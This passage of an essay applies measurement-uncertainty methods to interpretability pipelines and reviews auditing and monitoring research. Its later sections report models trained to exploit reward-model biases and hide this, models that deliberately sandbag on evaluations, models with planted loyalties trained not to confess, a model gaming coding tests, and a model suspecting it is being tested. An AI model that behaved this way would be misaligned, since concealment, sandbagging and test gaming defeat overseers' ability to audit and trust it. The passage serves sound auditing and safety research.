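Averaging over many reruns would make the team's result more accurate but its stated uncertainty far more misleading. Assuming normal distributions, the uncorrected range with *k* = 2 would contain the true value about 86% of the time before averaging, instead of 95%. If averaging reduced the random part from 34% to 10%, the typical error would fall to 32%, but the narrower range would contain the true value only 16% of the time.

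Analysts can correct for some known faults. Zhang, Zheng and Wang did this when they shifted attribution-patching estimates by the median error of a representative sample. An unrecognised error still affects the result but can't appear in the budget, so the 34% covers only the sources the analyst thought to include.

### Cut-offs and the Monte Carlo method

With *k* = 2, the fully correlated budget has a range of −0.03 to 0.59, but a share can't be negative. The propagation law gives only a standard deviation, and the symmetrical range comes from assuming a normal distribution.

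The Monte Carlo method avoids this assumption. A program draws a random value for each input from its distribution, accounting for any correlations, and calculates *Y*. It repeats this many times, and the middle 95% of the results gives the range. JCGM uses this method as the benchmark for whether the propagation law is accurate enough in a particular case.

For a product of three independent factors, the exact relative uncertainty is √(1.01 × 1.04 × 1.0625 − 1), which also rounds to 34%. The uncertainty of a real pipeline is harder to calculate this way because real pipelines contain cut-offs, and Li has shown how often a small change moves a feature across one.

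For example, suppose a feature counts as being about Texas only if its description scores at least 0.8, and counting it would add 0.2 to the final share. Its score is 0.79, with a standard uncertainty of 0.05. A tiny change in the score doesn't change the share, so the sensitivity coefficient is 0 and, under the propagation law, the score contributes no uncertainty to the share. But the true score has a 42% chance of being above the cut-off. The resulting standard deviation in the share is 0.2 × √(0.42 × 0.58), or about 0.10, which is more than the total uncertainty in the budget above.

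JCGM also allows estimating the effect with a larger step, by moving the input up and down by its full uncertainty and halving the difference between the results. Here that gives the correct answer, 0.10. But if the score were 0.74, neither step would reach the cut-off, and the estimate would be 0 instead of the correct 0.06. The Monte Carlo method gives the correct answer in both cases.

### Rerunning every stage

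Sampling from assumed distributions still requires a formula for *Y* and an uncertainty for every input. A more direct method is to rerun the pipeline many times, varying everything that could reasonably have been different, and record the final share each time.

| Stage | What to change between runs |
|---|---|
| Dictionary training | Starting weights and sample of training text |
| Attribution | Paraphrases of the prompt and method settings |
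| Pruning | The cut-off, within a reasonable range |
| Labelling | Passages, explainer and wording of its instructions |

The spread of the results includes correlations and jumps at cut-offs without anyone having to model them. JCGM accepts this as a valid statistical evaluation but notes that time and resources rarely allow it. For interpretability, training the dictionary takes the most resources. A nested design with five dictionaries, four attribution runs per dictionary, and three labelling runs per graph produces 60 final results from only five rounds of training. The labelling has to be automatic, since an experienced analyst takes about two hours to read one graph and would need 120 hours for all 60 readings.

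Nesting also shows where the variation comes from. Suppose the dictionary, the attribution and the labelling contribute standard deviations of 0.06, 0.05 and 0.05. The total is √(0.06² + 0.05² + 0.05²), or about 0.09. A team that reruns only the labelling will report 0.05, little more than half the real spread. With just five dictionaries, the estimate of their contribution has a relative uncertainty of about 35%, but a rough estimate is better than leaving the contribution out.

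The reruns can also test a budget. If the budget predicts a spread of 0.09 and the reruns have a spread of 0.15, the budget leaves out a source or a correlation. The comparison should include only the sources that varied between runs.

Rerunning the pipeline can't reveal an error that is the same every time, such as missing the influence that fixed attention patterns hide. The measured variation also depends on which alternatives are tried. There is no natural distribution of explainers to sample from, as there is for random seeds, and someone who reruns the pipeline with three closely related language models as explainers will find less variation than someone who picks three unrelated ones.

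There appears to be no published uncertainty budget for a full interpretability pipeline. Méloux and colleagues come closest. In one experiment on GPT-2 small, they varied the resampling, averaging, intervention type, scoring method and pruning together. The runs produced many different circuits for one task, and no method consistently gave more stable circuits. The experiment applies the rerun approach only to the middle of a pipeline, without a dictionary or labels, and it measures the overlap between circuits instead of the uncertainty of a stated quantity.

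Engineering is in a similar position when simple models stand in for computationally demanding simulations. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) warns that explanations of these models can look more precise than they are. The simulation data already contain approximation errors, which carry over into the explanations. The survey recommends resampling the data to estimate the effect of these errors.

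### No reference standard

JCGM describes measurement as involving comparison with a standard. A shop compares its scales with a reference weight, which a laboratory has compared with a better one, and so on up to the definition of the kilogram. Interpretability has no equivalent final standard. For example, there is no large language model for which everyone agrees that Texas features carry 28% of the influence on an answer.

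This is the most serious objection to borrowing from metrology, because people find systematic errors mainly by measuring something whose value they already know. Without a known value to check against, a budget can describe how much the results vary, but its allowance for bias rests on judgement.

Adel, Bilson and colleagues at the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, are more optimistic in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (2024). They treat a trained network as a measurement model even though nobody derived it from physics. They also suggest that explainable AI supports traceability, the unbroken link between a measurement and a standard, and aims to provide reference standards for AI systems. But an explanation can't serve as a standard until someone has calibrated the method that produced it, so their suggestion assumes we can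 already calibrate explanation methods.

One of their examples suggests a better idea. Thermocouples, which measure temperature through a voltage, drift when they get very hot. The laboratory developed one that contains a small piece of metal with a known melting point. When the metal melts, the user knows the true temperature and can correct the reading. Interpretability researchers could do something similar by training a mechanism they understand into the model under study and checking on every run whether the pipeline reports it correctly. A planted mechanism may be simpler than those the model learned by itself, so the check would be better at detecting gross faults than at estimating the bias for "Texas".

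### A measurand with no single value

The more accurate a measurement needs to be, the more precisely the measurand must be defined. JCGM gives the example of a steel bar about a metre long. Its length can be measured to the nearest millimetre without further definition, but measuring it to the nearest micrometre requires a stated temperature and pressure, because both affect the bar's length.

"Features about Texas" is a loose definition by comparison. It might include features for Houston, for cowboys, or for US states in general. Suppose the narrowest reasonable reading gives a share of 0.20 and the broadest gives 0.36. If we treat every value between them as equally likely, the loose definition adds a relative uncertainty of 16%, which raises the total from 34% to 37%. Writing a rule for what counts would take almost no effort and would remove this uncertainty.

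A harder problem is that the share depends on the dictionary, because a different dictionary may split the Texas feature or absorb it into another. The model alone may not determine a true share, in which case it makes little sense to ask how far a result is from it.

JCGM has a partial answer. If a phenomenon has a distribution of values instead of a single one, the measurands are the quantities that describe the distribution. An analyst could define the measurand as the average share over dictionaries trained by a stated recipe, which makes the result from one dictionary a single draw. The analyst could also define it for one particular dictionary. The variation between seeds then drops out of the budget and the reported uncertainty shrinks, but the result is much less informative about the model. Both definitions are legitimate, but readers can't interpret the uncertainty without knowing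 which one the analyst used.

### Labels are categories

The propagation law applies to quantities, but a label such as "Texas" is a category with no size, so the labels "Texas", "oil" and "cowboys" have no meaningful standard deviation. The official vocabulary of metrology states that measurement does not apply to such properties and uses the term "examination" instead.

To fill this gap, *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each possible category a probability. The probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p<sub>K</sub>* add up to 1 and describe the uncertainty about the category, as a probability distribution does for a quantity.

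Bilson and colleagues compare seven ways of reducing a list of category probabilities to one number. With six categories, the distributions (0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.46, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) both give the first category the highest probability, 0.5. A measure based only on the highest probability therefore rates them equally uncertain, at 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. Entropy, which uses all the probabilities, gives 0.84 for the first and 0.50 for the second. The probabilities can't be recovered from any such number, so they recommend passing the full list to the next stage.

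If the next stage calculates a quantity *z*, and category *k* would give it the mean μ<sub>*k*</sub> and standard deviation σ<sub>*k*</sub>, then

mean of *z* = μ = Σ *p<sub>k</sub>*μ<sub>*k*</sub>,

variance of *z* = Σ *p<sub>k</sub>*σ<sub>*k*</sub>² + Σ *p<sub>k</sub>*(μ<sub>*k*</sub> − μ)².

The first sum is the uncertainty within each category, and the second comes from not knowing the category. For example, suppose a feature carries 0.10 of the influence, with a standard uncertainty of 0.02, and is about Texas with probability 0.7. If it is about anything else, it adds nothing to the Texas share. Its expected contribution is 0.07, with a variance of 0.00028 + 0.0021 and a standard uncertainty of about 0.05. Nearly nine-tenths of the variance comes from not knowing the category, so measuring the influence more precisely would barely reduce the uncertainty.

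The framework needs adapting for feature descriptions. Bilson and colleagues assume a fixed list of categories, while an explainer can write any sentence. Asking a yes-or-no question, such as whether the feature is about Texas, avoids this problem. Trustworthy probabilities are harder to find. Using the share of explainers that agree would ignore the biases they have in common, and checking the probabilities properly requires features with known meanings.

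Even good probabilities may not carry over to new data. Bilson and colleagues trained a classifier to identify types of land, such as forest or cropland, in satellite images of an area of Scotland from 2020. It was wrong on 1.2% of other pixels from that year and 5.7% of pixels from 2021 images of the same area. The probabilities deteriorated even more, with their score rising from 0.08 to 0.57 on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than knowing only how common each type is. If a year's difference in the images has this effect, probabilities calibrated on one language model's features may well be unreliable for another's.

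### A worst-case floor for *k* stages

A different approach is to prove a minimum for the total error. Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, does this for systems that alternate between retrieving documents and writing text. An attribution method then has to work out which documents caused which claims. The difficulty is that a language model sometimes writes from memory and produces text that looks as if it came from the documents. Let ε be an upper limit on how often this happens at each stage. For any attribution method, there is a system with *k* stages on which its expected error is at least

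1 − (1 − ε)<sup>*k*</sup>.

The floor is one minus the result of the product rule, with *p* = 1 − ε. When ε = 0.10, it is 19% for two stages, 34% for four and 65% for ten. The theorem applies even to methods that can read the model's weights and run many interventions.

However, the theorem covers only the worst case. Guo constructs a system and a set of inputs for which text from memory and text from documents can't be told apart, but real systems may leave detectable differences. The theorem therefore doesn't set an error floor for any particular system. Guo suggests that the 19% floor is consistent with an 18.9-point gap in precision between two kinds of attribution method, but the thesis's own table puts the gap at 16.8 points, and a gap between two methods isn't an error rate.

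The theorem also concerns retrieval systems, not interpretability pipelines. An explainer that describes a feature from general knowledge rather than the evidence would create a similar problem, but nobody has measured how often this happens at each stage. Until someone does, a result calculated with an assumed value of ε is only an illustration and can't be used as a bound.

Another of Guo's theorems is more useful for drawing up a budget. If each of *k* stages has its own quality, diagnosing them all takes at least *k* scores that vary continuously with those qualities, so a single score isn't enough when *k* is at least 2. An average of 0.75 across two stages, for example, could come from qualities of 0.9 and 0.6 or from 0.6 and 0.9.

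Guo tested whether this matters in practice by giving 32 practitioners reports on a system with two planted faults. Nine of the 11 people who saw a separate score for each stage found both faults, compared with 3 of the 11 who saw conventional scores that mix the stages together and 4 of the 10 who saw no scores. The groups are too small to show that mixed scores are worse than none, but the result favours publishing every row of an uncertainty budget along with the total.

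## Testing the final explanation directly

Researchers can address worries about accumulated error by testing the final explanation directly. If it correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the model, the reliability of the steps that suggested it matters much less. A noisy dictionary and a poor explainer can still produce a good hypothesis, and the test will show whether it is right.

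OpenAI gives an example of this approach on its alignment blog. To find the features behind a model's misaligned behaviour, its researchers took 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers to the same prompts, and picked the 100 features whose attribution scores differed most between the two. They then measured separately whether each feature causes the behaviour. An error in the attribution scores could not make a feature pass this test if it didn't cause the behaviour.

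The strength of the reply depends on the test. Let *p* be the chance that the pipeline's claim is right, *a* the chance that a right claim passes the test, and *b* the chance that a wrong one passes. Then

P(right | passed) = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Suppose the pipeline is right only 30% of the time and the test passes 90% of right claims. If the test also passes 5% of wrong claims, a claim that passes has an 89% chance of being right, so the pipeline's unreliability does little harm. If the test passes 40% of wrong claims, that chance drops to 49%.

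### How wrong claims can pass

Some common tests are easy to pass, including the coarse interventions of Ameisen and colleagues. A wrong claim that predicts only whether an output will rise or fall has about an even chance of passing. If a researcher can choose among ten layers and a wrong claim has a 10% chance of passing at each, it will pass somewhere 65% of the time, assuming the layers are independent. Changing 30 features together may have the predicted effect because of only five of them, which leaves the other 25 labels untested. Testing on new prompts prevents double dipping but doesn't solve any of these problems.

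A successful intervention may also test only one part of an explanation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other rebuilds the activation from the description alone. The researchers applied this method to Claude Opus 4.6 as it completed a rhyming couplet about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The description of the activation at the end of the first line suggested that the model already planned to end the second with "rabbit".

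To test this, the researchers replaced the rabbit references in the description with mouse references, rebuilt an activation from each version, and steered the model along the difference between the two. With strong enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the steering worked only about half the time. This is decent evidence for the plan. But the description also mentioned a header reading "Foolish poetry!" and quoted lines of verse that weren't in the prompt, and the intervention worked despite these errors because it didn't depend on those claims.

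Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* was an early attempt to check a whole hypothesis rather than only the part that was easiest to test. It objected that researchers evaluated interpretations with ad hoc methods and their own judgement. Its method swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies this shouldn't matter, then checks whether the model still behaves the same. The hypothesis has to be precise enough to specify every permitted swap, and a paragraph written by an explainer is rarely that precise.

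### The same output from a different mechanism

Matching the model's output is weaker evidence than predicting the effect of a change, because different mechanisms can produce the same output. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note that he calls very preliminary, shows how a transcoder can learn the wrong one. The original network takes the absolute value of each number in its input, using two ReLU units per number:

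*y<sub>i</sub>* = ReLU(*x<sub>i</sub>*) + ReLU(−*x<sub>i</sub>*).

A transcoder trained on random inputs learned these units almost exactly. Olah then made one particular input, *p* = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder now learned an additional feature that had memorised this input. Its contribution to the output was

*p* · ReLU(λ(*p* · *x*) − *b*),

where λ and *b* are learned numbers. Nothing in the original network treats *p* as special.

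For example, suppose λ = 1 and *b* = 2. On the input *p*, the product *p* · *x* is 3, so the feature has the value 1 and correctly outputs *p*. The original mechanism needs three active units, while the memorised version needs one active feature, so the sparsity penalty favours memorising. Now suppose the input's first number is lowered to 0.5 and the transcoder's other features stay off, as they do at *p*. The table shows the first three numbers.

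| Input | Original network's output | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.5, 1, 1) | (0.5, 1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |

The transcoder predicts the first output perfectly, so a researcher who measured only that output would accept its explanation. But that explanation also implies that the first input controls the other two outputs, which is false. Intervening on the original network and measuring all three outputs reveals the mistake. The example therefore supports testing by intervention, as long as the test covers every effect the explanation implies.

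Olah's suggested remedy is to add a penalty during training,

‖*J*<sub>original</sub> − *J*<sub>transcoder</sub>‖²,

where each *J* contains the derivative of every output with respect to every input. In the example, the reconstruction error at *p* is 0, but this penalty is 6, because six derivatives are 1 when they should be 0. The penalty removed the memorised feature from the toy model, although some of the remaining features were slightly distorted.

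It may work less well in real models. A transcoder can get around it by learning features that have large weights but are barely active. A real model's derivatives also contain interference between features that share neurons, which a transcoder perhaps shouldn't copy. But Olah notes that each transcoder has to match the model after a single step, which limits how far its mechanism can differ.

### Circuits that leave out the mistakes

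An explanation can also pass because most of the test cases are easy. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, 2026) tested whether circuits reproduce a model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. On the Mary-and-John task, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 test prompts. They replaced everything outside each circuit with average activations and checked whether the circuit chose the same name as the full model. ACDC and Edge Pruning are automated methods for removing connections a circuit doesn't need. A faithfulness of 1 again means the circuit matches the model's average preference.

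| Circuit | Faithfulness | Same answer when the model is right | Same answer when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

An overall score would hide this failure because the model's errors are rare. The hand-built circuit agrees with the model on about 98.8% of all prompts, but a program that always gave the correct name would agree on 99.1%.

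The rarity of errors doesn't fully explain why the circuits miss them. Gemma-2-2B was wrong on 38% of the examples that the researchers used to find a circuit for hard science questions. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of its right answers but only 54.4% of its wrong ones. On the Mary-and-John task, giving errors half the total weight during an ACDC search raised agreement on errors from 9.3% to 37.0% but lowered agreement on right answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

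Close calls are a better explanation for some tasks. Models tend to make mistakes when two answers have similar scores, and a small disturbance can then change which one the model chooses. On the science questions, one circuit for Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 80.0% of right answers and 54.9% of errors, but only 46.7% of the right answers that were as close as the errors. That circuit is bad at close calls in general. On the Mary-and-John task, however, every circuit did worse on errors than on equally close right answers.

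Zhang and colleagues then searched for the parts missing from the hand-built circuit. They restored attention head outputs at 63 combinations of head and position, and tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new prompts. It reproduced 75.1% of the model's 225 errors, up from 14.2%, while agreement on right answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions with the same structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors. The larger circuit matched 137 more errors but 106 fewer right answers, so overall agreement rose by just 31 prompts, and a researcher who looked only at that score would see almost no reason to add the missing heads.

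Many of these errors depended on the object in the sentence. When the researchers replaced the information that the restored heads took from a word such as "bone" with information from "snack", the circuit switched to the correct name in 107 of the 137 cases. Anyone investigating a failure needs to know how an irrelevant word can lead GPT-2 to the wrong name, but the original circuit only explains how it finds the right one.

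### Planted answers

Researchers can measure how often wrong explanations pass a test if they know the right answer in advance. One way to know the right answer for a circuit is to build the network around a known mechanism. Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind researchers released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know the transformer's circuit from the start. These weights look quite different from trained weights, so success on them is weak evidence about ordinary models.

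Synthetic benchmarks, such as *SynthSAEBench* and the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, do the same for dictionaries, but they don't test the later steps of labeling features and explaining what the model does.

Auditing games also cover the later steps. One group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and another group, or an AI agent, tries to discover it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built a well-known target model from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained it on invented documents about 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, in the reward models that score answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal this. Three of four human teams found the hidden objective.

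In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same challenge to an AI agent with interpretability tools, and the agent also succeeded. But according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the target's own data and failed with one trained without the invented documents. The SAE may therefore have been a complicated way to search the training data.

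Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed this advantage by training both an SAE and their description method on generic text. The SAE didn't reliably help a newer agent. It revealed features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. Agents given the written descriptions could find the connection without access to the training data. But when agents could search only the part of the data that contained the invented documents, search alone worked well and the descriptions added nothing.

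Prior knowledge partly helped produce these descriptions, because the researchers trained both tools at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models. An auditor who didn't know the answer would have to find the right layer some other way.

### What interpretability adds to an audit

A deliberate opponent can mislead an audit. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute in which a red team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests. The others were harmless but could have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. In the first phase, the blue team auditing the models classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one underperforming model and wrongly flagged all three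 harmless ones.

Probes for deception gave better evidence than reading transcripts or trying different prompts. They correctly flagged an underperforming model on many tasks, but the odd habits also triggered them, and the team had trouble deciding when to trust them. The most useful method, training on a single correct answer, didn't involve interpretability. It restored the full performance of every underperforming model, but it sometimes improved harmless models as well, and the blue team still classified only two of five models correctly in the second phase. Taylor and colleagues tried SAEs only after learning the answers, so their partial success is weak evidence of how well SAEs would work in a real audit.

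Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to Russia's interests, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses.

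With ordinary chat alone, a guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used a second language model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or changed activations helped mainly with targets that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. Averaged over five such tools, success with these targets rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training against confessing, the same tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Steering models towards honesty was the worst choice, at 22.3% overall, because it made them admit to faults they didn't have and sent the agent after false leads.

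The interpretability tools did better in some individual cases. For one model that opposed AI regulation, chat alone succeeded in 1 of 16 runs, and chat with SAEs succeeded in 8. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, succeeded in 14. The interpretability tools therefore detected something real, but the best prompting tools, which are simpler, succeeded in 15.

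The agent often failed at the last step to use good evidence from the earlier ones. One target cheated on programming problems by writing code that recognised the test cases, and the SAE revealed features for the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the behaviour. A stronger agent might use the same evidence better, so these results are a poor guide to what the tools could eventually contribute. The targets may also have been unusually easy, because narrow training of this kind tends to leave readable traces in a model's activations.

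### Use in monitoring

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved towards judging their tools by practical results. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) reports that the DeepMind team has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly and measuring progress empirically. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic, from trying to fully explain neural networks to safety work that should produce results within 18 months. One reason is that more of newer models' reasoning happens outside the text they write, so monitors that read only text may miss more.

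Such a monitor can be useful without a correct account of the mechanism, as long as it separates worrying from ordinary behaviour. Even that separation is hard to check when the target is something a model never states. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their descriptions to estimate how often Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They had no record of the model's real beliefs, so they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic and checked whether the estimate fell. It fell or stayed the same in all eleven, but this again tests only the direction of an effect. They warn against reading an estimate of 20% as a 20% chance that the model suspects a test.

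Relying on a later test is also harder to justify in monitoring. An auditor can spend a day checking one suspicion by intervention, but a monitor has to judge large numbers of conversations as they happen, so the reliability of its own output matters more. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 90% of dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Fewer than one in 100 of its alarms will be real. People or other monitors can check the alarms, but this won't reveal the dangerous conversations it missed.

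The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. Lindsey says it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations.
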